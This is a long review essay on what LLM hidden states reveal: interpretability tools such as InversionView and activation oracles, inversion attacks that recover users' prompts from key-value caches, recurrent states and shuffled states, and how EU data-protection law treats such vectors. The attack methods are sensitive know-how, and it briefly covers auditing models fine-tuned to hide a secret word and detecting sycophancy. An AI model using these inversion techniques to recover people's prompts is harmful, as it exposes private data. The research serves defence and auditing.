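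The theorem only guarantees that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training can find one. They ran four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the sentences about two people. With a neural network as the alignment map, they got perfect alignment for all four models even when the models' weights were random. The theorem doesn't cover this result, because it assumes that the model can do the task, and random models can't. The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map aligned it almost perfectly at every stage of training.

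In a much smaller network that compares pairs of inputs, linear maps recovered the algorithm's variables well in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps recovered them almost perfectly in all three. A researcher who used only linear maps might have concluded that the third layer no longer represents these variables.

Linear maps also gave more sensible results on the Pythia models. On the largest model, they came close to perfect alignment only after full training, and their alignment improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy. This is a good reason to restrict the maps, because a linear map can compute less by itself and depends more on what the network has computed.

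Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task. Linear maps can also miss information. Sutter and colleagues cite work in which non-linear probes recovered sentence structure better than linear ones of the same size, and they recommend choosing the type of map case by case.

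Two of their experiments suggest more practical safeguards. The first is to test on new names. The non-linear map failed when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training, so it had probably memorised facts about particular names. The second is to try the alignment on a model with random weights, because an alignment that works equally well there is weak evidence about what training taught the model. An alignment that holds for new names and disappears on random weights would be much harder to explain by the map alone.

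### Inputs that the model treats as nearly the same

Exact equality can't show what a model keeps, because in an injective model only one prompt produces a given state. That is true whether the model relies on every word in the prompt or on just one. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, therefore look at all the inputs whose activations come close to a given one. (An activation here can be a hidden state or the output of one part of a layer.) For an activation z, they study the set

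{x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε},

where f(x) is the activation that input x produces, D is a measure of distance and ε is a threshold. If all the inputs in the set share a feature, the activation represents it clearly. If a feature varies freely within the set, the activation represents it faintly or not at all. Nearness matters because later parts of the model can pick up a large difference more easily than a tiny one.

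Listing every input would usually take too long, so Huang and colleagues train a second model to generate inputs from an activation. They add some randomness to vary the inputs, then run each one through the original model and measure how close its activation is to the given one. This check excludes inputs whose activations aren't close, but the generator could still miss some whose activations are. In a test with three-digit addition, where they could check every possible input, the generator had a reasonable chance of producing each input with a nearby activation.

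One of the models Huang and colleagues studied counts letters. Given "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:", it should answer 8, because the letter after the bar occurs eight times before the bar. The model has two layers and is right 99.5% of the time. They set ε to 0.1, so an input counted as near if its activation differed from the activation z by at most a tenth of z's length.

In one example, the model had to count the letter "g", which occurred three times. After the first layer's attention, the inputs with nearby activations at the target letter all had "g" as their target, but some contained three and others four. After the feedforward network, only inputs with exactly three remained nearby, so that step had made the count much clearer. In the second layer, attention copied the result to the colon, where the model gives its answer. The inputs near the copied activation still had a count of three,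 but their target letters were "c", "m" and others, so the activation had kept the count and mostly lost the letter, which was no longer needed.

Huang and colleagues write that the letter is mostly but not completely removed. Someone with the exact values might therefore still recover it. To check their account of the model, they replaced activations along this path with those from an input with one letter changed. The effect on the answer was what they expected.

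The threshold ε affects how detailed the description is. One example used the activation at the equals sign in the sum 550 + 737. With a very small ε, all the nearby inputs had a first number beginning with 5 and a second beginning with 7. With a larger ε, the two numbers could also be in the opposite order, and with a still larger one, the inputs shared only the 5. A single distance also treats all directions in the activation alike, but the model may respond more strongly to some than to others, so interventions are still needed to confirm what information it uses.

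The addition model also provides a clear case of information that is recoverable but unused. Its first-layer states at the plus sign barely differ between sums, with a maximum distance of 0.0184 on the same scale. Still, the inputs whose states were closest to that of 982 + 347 all had a first number beginning with 98, which suggests that the state stores those digits. When Huang and colleagues replaced this state with its average over the test set, removing any trace of the particular sum, the model's probabilities for each digit of the answer hardly changed, with a KL divergence below 0.000001.

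## Do tools that put hidden states into words only read back the prompt?

A probe tests for one property, which a researcher has to choose in advance. A verbaliser is a more flexible tool. It is a language model that takes hidden states from another model, called the target, and describes them in words or answers questions about them. But it has its own knowledge of the world, which makes its successes harder to interpret.

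Suppose a target model processes the text "United States". A researcher gives its hidden states to a verbaliser and asks for the country's currency, and the verbaliser answers "dollar". The target's states may have contained the currency. But the verbaliser could also have recovered the text "United States" from the states and supplied "dollar" from its own knowledge, which is called text inversion. In that case, the researcher would learn nothing about the target that they couldn't learn by reading the prompt.

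### How verbalisers work

Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) needs no training if the verbaliser is a copy of the target. The researcher runs a prompt such as "The name of the city is" through the copy, inserts one of the target's hidden states partway through, and lets the copy continue the text.

Latent interpretation tuning (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains the verbaliser on questions and answers about hidden states and gives it the states at every position. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this training to more tasks. In one of them, the verbaliser receives the states of some tokens and predicts the tokens just before or after them, which is close to training it for inversion.

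Natural language autoencoders don't need any questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a verbaliser to turn a hidden state h into a short text z, and a second model R to turn z back into a hidden state. Training minimises the average of

‖h − R(z)‖².

A verbaliser can do well on this measure by copying out the prompt, because the prompt determines the state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this failure but saw it only in part, in explanations that sometimes quote whole sentences. They point out that z has fewer than 500 tokens and that they trained on states from longer texts, so z can't copy those texts in full. But a verbaliser could still copy a short prompt or the most useful part of a long one.

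### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether a model could do well on earlier evaluations of verbalisers without hidden states. They used six sets of factual questions, such as which constellation a star belongs to. With Llama-3.1-8B, a model given only the text and the question averaged 0.64, the same as the tuned verbaliser, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral-8B, the text-only model averaged 0.68, the tuned verbaliser 0.61 and Patchscopes 0.27.

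In these tests, the target and the verbaliser were versions of the same model, so they encoded mostly the same facts. The tie therefore shows that the questions are a poor test of verbalisers, but it can't show how the verbaliser reached its answers.

Li and colleagues next tested whether inversion was a feasible way to answer the question. They trained inverters on 8.8 million web passages, much as Morris and colleagues had done for sentence embeddings. For Llama, the inverter rebuilt the text from the model's states at layer 15, and an ordinary copy of Llama answered the question from the rebuilt text alone.

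| Question | Original text | Tuned verbaliser (all states) | Text rebuilt from all states | Patchscopes (one state) | Text rebuilt from one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food's country | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete's position | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
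| Star's constellation | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Text rebuilt from all the hidden states scored within 0.01 of the original text on every task. Inversion could therefore account for most of the tuned verbaliser's score, but the verbaliser scored 0.08 higher on the two athlete tasks. Errors in the rebuilt text can't explain that gap, because the original text did no better.

The scoring may explain some of it, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which favours a verbaliser trained to answer briefly. But when Li and colleagues gave the text-reading model the same question-and-answer training, its scores on the athlete tasks fell to 0.52 and 0.39, so brevity may not be the whole explanation. In their results, a verbaliser that gets its states from layer 15 alone still beats inversion on both athlete tasks, at 0.68 and 0.83, although they write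 that inversion always beats it.

With a single state, inversion beat Patchscopes on three tasks and fell well short on the other three. But Patchscopes made one attempt for each layer of the verbaliser, and Li and colleagues counted it as correct if any attempt contained the answer. With only one attempt, Patchscopes scored between 0.06 and 0.16, and inversion did better on five of the six tasks.

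### When the two models know different things

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues invented people and gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and type of music. They fine-tuned the target model on biographies of these people, so that it learned facts the verbaliser had not been trained on.

In the first version, the attributes fitted stereotypes about the names, and the tuned verbaliser named the right country for 72% of people. Li and colleagues then shuffled the attributes among the people and trained a new target on the result, and the verbaliser's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers also matched the old, stereotyped attributes better than the ones the new target had learned, so it had evidently recovered the name and guessed the attributes from it.

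In a third version, the attributes themselves were made up, and both verbalisers scored zero on all of them. Li and colleagues then varied which model had learned the biographies. The table gives the average score over the six attributes.

| Which model learned the biographies | Patchscopes | Tuned verbaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Target and verbaliser | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Verbaliser only | 0.37 | 0.27 |

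The last row is the most damaging, because a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero when the target had no information about these people. Some of the score comes from guessing, since Li and colleagues limited each attribute to at most ten values in the tests where the verbaliser learned the biographies. But the verbalisers scored at least as well when the target lacked this information as when it had it.

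The zeros in the first row are harder to interpret. Someone who knows the biographies can work out a person's favourite food from a hidden state that encodes only the name. Anyone else needs the target to have added the food to the state, and it may have done so only faintly. Linear probes that Li and colleagues trained to find the attributes in the target's states averaged only 0.25, so even a perfect verbaliser might not have done much better.

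### Evidence that verbalisers can go beyond the text

Karvonen and colleagues replied with their own version of the shuffled test. Their verbalisers, called activation oracles, were trained on the original model's states, and never on the biographies. The target model's input was only "My name is" and a name. For three open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given attribute, so blind guessing should be right about 3% to 5% of the time. The oracles were therefore probably getting some facts from the target, though they missed most of them.

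Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tested the released oracles on more realistic problems and were much less impressed. They note that about 600,000 of the million training examples involve identifying words near a given position. So an oracle that mentions modular arithmetic when the model is about to correct itself may just have recovered those words from the previous sentence.

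Jakkli and colleagues gave a model either a complete problem or one missing a necessary fact. They took neutral phrases such as "That means we only need to" from the model's work on the complete problem and inserted them into its work on the incomplete one. The oracle received states for identical tokens, but the model had all the information it needed in only one version. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions when asked whether information was missing. They don't report a probe for this test, so it isn't clear how readable the difference was.

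They also asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. About 10% of its answers were correct and specific, and only about 5% remained after they removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. In another 15 cases, they changed the earlier reasoning but kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight, each time by repeating a keyword from just before those tokens. The states it was given therefore carried information from earlier in the text, but the oracle may have used them only to recover the wording.

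A separate problem is that the oracle could answer from facts it had learned in training instead of from the hidden states. When Jakkli and colleagues asked it about topics that Chinese models censor, it sometimes answered better without any hidden states. It was a fine-tuned copy of the same Chinese model and had already learned the facts.

Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that some of these tests understate what oracles can do. On a task about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle was right only 50% of the time because it usually answered "No". But the probability it gave to "Yes" separated cases where "Yes" was correct from those where "No" was correct well, with an AUC of 0.83. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing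 would score 0.5.

This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who reported AUCs of 0.55 to 0.60 on their own sycophancy test, because a bias towards "No" wouldn't lower those figures.

Bauer and colleagues' result on backtracking is better evidence that these tools do more than read back the prompt. The oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when given only the last state, and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than the target model's when it was asked the same question with the full text. Recovering the text alone would be unlikely to produce that advantage, though the oracle's training in answering questions might have helped.

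Jakkli and colleagues did find one clear success for the oracle. They added a small "pirate" vector to a model's hidden states, which barely changed the text the model wrote. The oracle detected the change, but a language model reading that text did not.

### One text, three secret words

The clearest evidence that these tools do more than read back the prompt comes from Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (September 2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*. They fine-tuned three copies of each of four open models to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The secret words were "moon", "ship" and "snow", one for each copy. They ran the copies on four prompts that asked for the secret but contained none of the three words, and put the hidden states into words using natural language autoencoders already trained for the original models.

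All three copies of a model received the same prompt, and the same verbaliser described their hidden states. A copy's own secret word appeared in its explanations at 12% to 25% of positions in the prompt, and another copy's word appeared at no more than 2.8%. At one token of "What is the secret word in this text?", the explanation for one copy of Gemma-3-12B mentioned the moon, another mentioned a ship, and the third mentioned snow.

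Text inversion and the verbaliser's own knowledge would each give the same answer for all three copies, so the difference in answers has to come from the hidden states.

This is a fairly easy case, however. Fine-tuning a model to think about one word may shift its states in the same direction almost everywhere, much as the pirate vector does. A fact that the model recalls briefly, or a reason it is about to change its answer, could be much harder to detect. Most explanations also didn't mention the word, so an auditor who didn't know what to look for would have to notice it among many other claims.

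Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested their explanations by changing them. Claude Opus 4.6 had read the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the explanation of its hidden state at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit. A verbaliser that had rebuilt the line might have guessed the rhyme "rabbit" by itself. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, used R to turn both versions into hidden states, and added the difference to the model's state. The model's next line changed to fit the edited explanation about half the time.

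The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. In a second test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, and changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation made the model give more odd numbers, although the edit didn't mention any numbers. Interventions like these help show what a model uses, but they can't show that the verbaliser went beyond the text, because the reward rule was in the prompt.

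### Making inversion the first step

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026), which shares authors with Rep2Text, treats inversion as a useful first step. An inverter rebuilds the text from a last-token state without access to any question. A separate language model then answers questions using only the rebuilt text, which a reader can inspect before trusting the answer.

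The inverter first learns to reproduce the original text, as Rep2Text did. It then writes eight attempts for each hidden state. Other models score each attempt by whether it supports correct answers to questions about the original text's gist and details, and a rule checks its names and numbers. Further training makes the inverter more likely to produce better attempts than worse ones.

| Target model | Best verbaliser that answers directly | Inverter before preference training | Inverter after it |
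|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.492 | 0.389 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.516 | 0.411 | 0.638 |

These are average scores on questions about texts of up to 64 tokens. The inverter in the table is a four-billion-parameter Qwen model, so a verbaliser needn't be a copy of its target. Li and colleagues' tuned verbaliser had scored at most 0.20 on any task when Ministral read Llama's states. That result now looks more like a weakness of how the verbaliser was trained than a general limit.

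The gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the same Qwen3-32B model that scored the attempts in training also answered and graded the test questions. The rebuilt texts also became less readable. For Llama, repeated phrases made up at least half of the text in more than a third of them.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the method on one-sentence summaries of patient notes. Simple rules checked the names, ages and sexes, and a different model graded the medical details. The direct verbalisers invented a patient's name in 87% to 99% of cases, compared with 10% for the new method when Llama served as its own inverter. The new method mostly avoided false names by leaving names out, and it found the right name only 3% of the time. It got the patient's sex right no more often than a model that hadn't seen the text.

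On questions about the input text, a method that only reconstructs that text can therefore outscore verbalisers that answer directly from the hidden states. A high score on such questions is not evidence that a verbaliser reveals anything else about the target.

### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test of whether a verbaliser reports something about the target itself would include:

- A text-only baseline. A model with the same knowledge as the verbaliser gets the original text and the same questions, with as many attempts and as much room to answer. If it does equally well, the questions don't require hidden states.
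- An inversion baseline. An inverter rebuilds the text from exactly the states that the verbaliser receives, and another model answers from the result. This matters most when the verbaliser gets only one or a few states, because a text-only model then has more of the text to work with.
- Facts that the target knows but that appear in neither the text nor the verbaliser's training. The secret words meet this condition fairly well, since the verbaliser knows the word "moon" but not which copy is hiding it.

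Jakkli and colleagues' conference paper, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, also recommends running the verbaliser with no hidden states, which measures how well it does by guessing. Giving it states from a target that never learned the fact is a stricter check, because those states still contain the prompt. A probe should also be able to find the fact in the states of the target that did learn it. Otherwise, the verbaliser may fail because the fact isn't in the states.

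## Where do hidden states leave the user's control, and how does the law treat them?

A company might let outsiders check its model by sending them hidden states instead of users' prompts. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models, mentions safety auditing and shared inference as ways internal states can reach third parties. Other systems store or send vectors to save time or memory. Whether the recipient can recover the text depends mostly on which vectors they receive and whether they have the model's weights.

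| Where the vectors go | What the recipient gets | Who usually has the weights | Recovery that applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a device that runs the first layers to a server that runs the rest | The full set of states from one layer | The server's operator, and anyone if the model is public | Exact, token by token |
| Between volunteers' machines that each run a few layers | The full set of states from one layer | Anyone, if the model is public | Exact, token by token; otherwise trained classifiers |
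| To a store of cached keys and values | Keys and values at every position, usually from every layer | The company running the model; the store's owner if the model is public | Exact, token by token, using keys instead of states |
| To a store of recurrent states | A fixed-size state from each recurrent layer | As for cached keys and values | Probes for particular facts |
| To a vector database | One sentence embedding per passage | The embedding model's owner, and anyone if the model is open | Trained inverters, sometimes exact for short passages |
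| To an outside auditor | Anything from one state to the full set | Depends on the audit | Exact with the weights and the full set; otherwise trained inverters |

Recovering the text exactly requires the weights of the layers that produced the hidden states. A volunteer who runs layers 11 to 20 receives the states from layer 10, and must run a guess at the text through layers 1 to 10 to test it. If the model is public, the volunteer can download those layers. A server that receives states from a phone likewise needs the layers that ran on the phone, so sending states instead of text hides little from the server's operator if the operator supplied those layers.

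### Cached keys and values

A decoder writes its reply one token at a time, and each new token attends to everything before it. To avoid repeating work, the model stores two vectors per position in each layer. With xᵢ for the normalised hidden state that goes into attention at position i, they are

kᵢ = Rᵢ W_K xᵢ and vᵢ = W_V xᵢ,

where W_K and W_V are weight matrices and Rᵢ is the rotation that encodes position in many newer models. The key kᵢ helps determine how much attention later positions pay to position i, and the value vᵢ is what they receive from it. Later tokens can't change either vector, so the model can keep both in a key-value cache.

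These caches are large. Llama-3.1-8B stores 1,024 key entries and 1,024 value entries per token in each of its 32 layers. At 16 bits per entry, that is 128 kilobytes per token, or about 13 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. Services therefore often move the cache to other memory or other machines. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, write that services almost always leave it unencrypted, because encryption would slow them down too much. (This is a different Luo from the one who studied volunteers' machines.)

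The company running a model usually has the text already, so it doesn't need to invert the cache. The exception is confidential computing, where protected hardware is supposed to hide the prompt even from the company operating the machine. Luo, Shao and colleagues point out that fast services of this kind deliberately keep the cache outside that hardware. A separate storage company or a thief could also obtain the cache without the text.

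Nikolaou and colleagues name a leaked cache as a natural setting for SipIt, although SipIt compares hidden states and a cache contains keys and values. If W_V is square and invertible, an observer can undo the multiplication:

xᵢ = W_V⁻¹ vᵢ.

In the first layer, xᵢ comes directly from the token's embedding, so a lookup gives the token. The method worked almost perfectly on LLaMA-7B. Many newer models have matrices that shorten the vectors, so the multiplication has no unique inverse. In Llama-3.1-8B they go from 4,096 entries to 1,024, and the method failed. It worked on Llama-3.2-1B, which Luo, Shao and colleagues attribute to the high rank of its matrices relative to its hidden states. But that model shortens 2,048 entries to 512, the same ratio as in Llama-3.1-8B, so there must be another reason.

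Their second attack avoids the inverse altogether. It works like SipIt but compares keys instead of hidden states. With K for the leaked key entry and K(t) for the one that candidate t produces after the tokens already recovered, the observer looks for the token that minimises

‖K − K(t)‖.

To save time, the attack tries tokens in batches of 256, starting with those to which the model assigns the highest probability. It accepts a token as soon as its distance is more than three standard deviations below the average for its batch. About 0.13% of wrong tokens also pass this test by chance. If the right token is tested 64th, the chance that none of the 63 before it passes is about 92%. Over 20 such tokens in a row, the chance that no wrong token passes is below 20%.

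An observer who can feed known prompts to the model and see the resulting caches can choose a better threshold. The table shows the attack's ROUGE-L scores with this improvement on 1,000 samples of real chatbot conversations. ROUGE-L measures how many words are recovered in the right order and has a maximum of 1.

| Model that produced the cache | Weights the observer has | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
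|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | The same | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The same | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | The original Llama-3.1-8B | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | LLaMA-7B | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

With the right weights, the attack recovers nearly everything from any one layer. Luo, Shao and colleagues also call it highly effective against fine-tuned models, which is true of the first layer but not of the middle one. Someone with the whole cache can still choose which layer to attack. The two models in the last row have almost the same architecture, although the researchers describe it as a test across different architectures. The attack more likely failed there because the models' weights came from separate training runs.

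A third attack loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". It takes one pass and averages a ROUGE-L of about 0.42, but it needs the cache from every layer. Against the fine-tuned model, it scored 0.42 using only the original weights, close to the 0.45 it scored against the original model. A model can apparently recover text from a closely related model's cache even where matching individual keys fails.

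Luo, Shao and colleagues propose a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache with secret matrices and shuffles its entries within blocks. They report that it reduces the reconstructions to noise and usually adds less than 1% to response time.

Some attacks don't require reading the cache. PromptPeek, an earlier attack that Luo, Shao and colleagues discuss, exploits services that reuse one user's cache when another user's prompt begins the same way. An ordinary user can work out someone else's prompt by submitting guesses and watching for signs of reuse. Luo, Shao and colleagues consider this impractical on systems that store the cache in blocks of 16 tokens, because the attacker has to guess a whole block at once. Their argument is convincing for unpredictable text, but if the prompt is a form letter with one unknown word, the attacker has far fewer possibilities to try.

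### What recurrent models retain

Some newer models, such as Qwen3.5, use a recurrent state instead of a key-value cache in part of their layers. This is a matrix S whose size stays the same however long the conversation gets. At each token, Qwen's recurrent layers update it to

S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ,

where k and v are the new token's key and value, I is the identity matrix, and the model sets the numbers α and β at each step. The factor α fades the old contents, the term with kkᵀ removes some of what the matrix held under similar keys, and the last term adds the new value. Each entry ends up as a mixture of many tokens, so a service can't delete one sentence by deleting its part of the matrix. Deleting from a key-value cache isn't clean either, because in deeper layers the entries for later tokens also depend on the earlier ones.

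In *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what someone could learn from a small part of this state. They gave Qwen3.5-2B invented personal histories, each containing one of four secret words and a private fact with four possible values. They trained linear probes on the histories of 384 other people. The probes received 8,192 of the state's 4.7 million entries, each reduced to a whole number from 0 to 8.

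In two runs with 128 new people each, the probes identified the private fact for 84% and 89% of them, compared with 25% by guessing. They identified the secret word for only 43% and 34%. After 24 more turns about public topics, they still identified the private fact 42% of the time. When otherwise identical conversations began with a different fact, the probes gave the original answer only 21% of the time.

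The information retained in the state also affected the model's preference between answers. Fu and colleagues transferred the recurrent state from one history to another that contained a different instruction, leaving the key-value cache unchanged. In all 384 pairs, the model's preference shifted towards the answer that matched the instruction in the first history.

They also estimated people's ages from comments by 300 synthetic authors. A probe with 8,192 state entries was off by 6.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The age didn't have to appear in the comments, so deleting explicit personal details from a prompt wouldn't necessarily prevent such a guess.

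In another experiment, the observer had only an ordinary account on a machine with a shared graphics processor, and no vectors. The observer sent public requests to stored sessions of a Granite model and measured the processor's total power use. The stored context affected which parts of the model ran, and therefore how long the work took. For 60 authors, the age estimates were wrong by 9.6 years on average, compared with 11.3 for the median guess. This small improvement required repeated requests, reference sessions for calibration and a service that let the observer add text to other people's sessions.

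Choosing among four known answers is also much easier than recovering unknown text. A hybrid model keeps a key-value cache in its attention layers, and someone who obtained both the cache and the recurrent state would probably learn more from the cache. The recurrent state matters most if a service keeps it after deleting the text and the cache. Fu and colleagues advise services to protect this state as carefully as the prompt that produced it, and to clear or recompute it between sessions.

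The evidence for all these leaks comes from experiments. Luo, Shao and colleagues ran published conversations through their own copies of the models, and Fu and colleagues attacked only their own workloads. Fu and colleagues cite a real leak from 2026, in which a misconfigured chat app exposed about 300 million messages from 25 million users. However, those messages were in plain text and could be read without inversion.

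### Are hidden states personal data?

Nikolaou and colleagues argue that hidden states are in effect the user's text, so anyone who stores or sends them should have the same duties as someone handling the text. Their argument may seem to contradict a July 2024 discussion paper in which the Hamburg data protection authority argued that large language models don't contain personal data, and that storing one is therefore not processing under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

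The Hamburg paper is about weights, which are the same for every user. Hidden states are computed from one person's text while the model is running, and the paper acknowledges that data protection law covers an AI system's inputs and outputs. Someone could therefore agree with the Hamburg paper about weights and with Nikolaou and colleagues about hidden states.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious about weights. Its Opinion 28/2024, published that December, says that authorities have to judge case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. To count as anonymous, the model must have an insignificant likelihood of those data being extracted from it, either directly or through queries. This opinion, too, is about models and the data used to train them.

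The legal treatment of hidden states starts with the GDPR's general definition of personal data, which covers information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, taking into account the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) explain how the Board would apply this test. They are still a draft, which was open for comments until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026).

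Under the draft, the assessment covers the data, restrictions on access, the extra information needed, the time and money required to obtain it, and current and foreseeable technology. A method doesn't count if the risk is insignificant in practice because identification would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or break a law that people obey. The Board warns against relying on a holder's lack of motivation and says that a ban in a contract isn't equivalent to a ban in law.

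The injectivity theorem matters little under this test. A last-token state may belong to only one prompt, but it doesn't identify anyone if nobody can find that prompt with reasonable effort. Approximate recovery can be enough to identify someone. Vec2Text, for example, recovered most patients' names in hospital notes, though it usually couldn't recover the full notes exactly.

Some hidden states are personal data even if nobody can invert them, because a company that stores them under a customer's account number can already connect them to that customer. Other hidden states can be inverted without revealing personal data. For example, recovering "What is the capital of France?" from a file with no account details reveals nothing about who asked. Treating hidden states as text is therefore a good rule for security, but it isn't enough to determine whether they are personal data under the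 law.

### The same data can be personal for one holder only

The EU Court of Justice ruled on a related problem in September 2025, in EDPS v SRB. After the bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte in pseudonymised form, so linking a comment to its author required additional information. Some commenters complained that the agency hadn't told them about Deloitte.

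In *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them. The case concerned comments that an agency collected and sent to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. Pseudonymisation can prevent a recipient from identifying the people who wrote the comments, even though the sender still can. But the Court judged the duty to inform people from the agency's point of view when it collected the comments, so the agency had that duty whether or not Deloitte could identify anyone. The Court also held that personal opinions are necessarily linked to the people who express them, which would apply to many prompts.

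The case was about written comments, so applying it to hidden states is an inference. The scope of the ruling is also still unclear. In *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) calls the ruling controversial and looks at how other courts have interpreted anonymisation since.

The European Commission tried to write its reading of the ruling into the GDPR. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes proposed in November 2025, would have added to the definition of personal data that data aren't necessarily personal just because someone could use them to identify a person. The Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor objected. In October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Negotiations on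 the final law can't begin until the European Parliament has a position, so the existing definition applies for now.

### Two holders of the same vectors

Suppose a clinic's software runs the sentence "Maria Keller, 47, has tested positive for HIV" through a language model. Two companies, A and B, receive all the hidden states from one layer, without the text or any account details. Only company A has the model's weights.

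Company A can run a search like SipIt. At the speed Nikolaou and colleagues measured for Llama, recovering a sentence of this length would take about 15 minutes on one graphics processor. That is hardly a disproportionate effort, so the states are very probably personal data for company A. A promise not to invert them would not change this by itself. If Maria Keller had a right to have the sentence erased, company A would probably have to delete the states as well as the text.

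Company B's position depends on more than the missing weights:

- If the model is public, company B can download it and do what company A can. Even if nobody tells it which model to use, Dong and colleagues found that hidden states usually reveal the public model behind a private one.
- If company B could easily hire someone to recover the text, that counts as a means available to company B. The EDPB gives a similar example of a business partner who lacks the skill but could pay for it.
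- If company B stores the states on the clinic's behalf, the draft guidelines apply the clinic's point of view, and the data are personal for both. Many vector databases and cloud stores work this way, so their owners would usually gain nothing by lacking the weights.
- If company B is reasonably likely to pass the states to company A, the draft treats them as indirectly personal for company B too.

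The states could be anonymous for company B if none of this applies, for example if B is an independent research institute that can't query the private model the states came from. Even then, the Board recommends checking again as technology improves. For sentence embeddings, vec2vec has already removed the need to query the original model.

The clinic collected the sentence as readable text about a named patient, so on the Court's reasoning it would have to tell her who receives the data, whether or not either company could read the vectors.

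## Can hidden states be protected without spoiling the model?

The clinic could try to protect Maria Keller by altering the hidden states before they leave its computers. Enough random noise would hide anything, but a server that runs the remaining layers still has to get good predictions out of the altered states.

Protecting hidden states conflicts with preserving the model's performance because the model and an attacker rely on the same hidden states. If a defence makes the states for "tested positive" and "tested negative" indistinguishable, an attacker can't recover the result, but the model can't answer questions about it either. A defence has to blur only the differences that identify the prompt but barely affect the model's predictions, perhaps whether a patient is 47 or 46. In Dong and colleagues' tests, two crude methods, dropout and noise in the embeddings, ruined the model before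 they stopped the attacker.

### Shuffled hidden states

Some researchers have tried to avoid the conflict by scrambling the states in a way that doesn't disrupt the computation. Layer normalisation, for example, uses a vector's mean and standard deviation, which don't depend on the order of its entries. PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, three schemes for running a model on other people's computers, therefore show a party real hidden states with the entries in a secret order. A state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, which can be arranged in about 10^13,020 orders. The schemes' designers argued that nobody could try them all.

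Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, showed that an attacker can recover the input text without finding the secret order used to shuffle the hidden states. Like SipIt, their attack runs candidate tokens through the model one position at a time. It sorts the entries of the candidate's state and the observed state by size before comparing them, because any two shuffles of the same vector give the same sorted list.

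In the toy decoder from the SipIt example, the secret prompt "ba" has the states (4, 0) and (2, 0). Suppose the attacker receives them as (0, 2) and (0, 4), with both the entries and the positions shuffled. As one-token prompts, a, b and c give the sorted states (0, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 3). Only b matches an observed state, so b comes first. After b, the three candidates give the sorted states (0, 2), (0, 6) and (2, 3). Only a matches the remaining state, so the attacker recovers both the tokens and their order.

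On 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens, with both entries and positions shuffled, the attack recovered every token of at least 99.0% of prompts from Gemma-2-2B and 97.6% from Llama-3.1-8B, whichever layer the states came from. The attack starts with the tokens to which the model assigns the highest probability and stops at a close enough match, so it usually doesn't need to search the whole vocabulary. On unshuffled states, it tries about 100 candidates per position.

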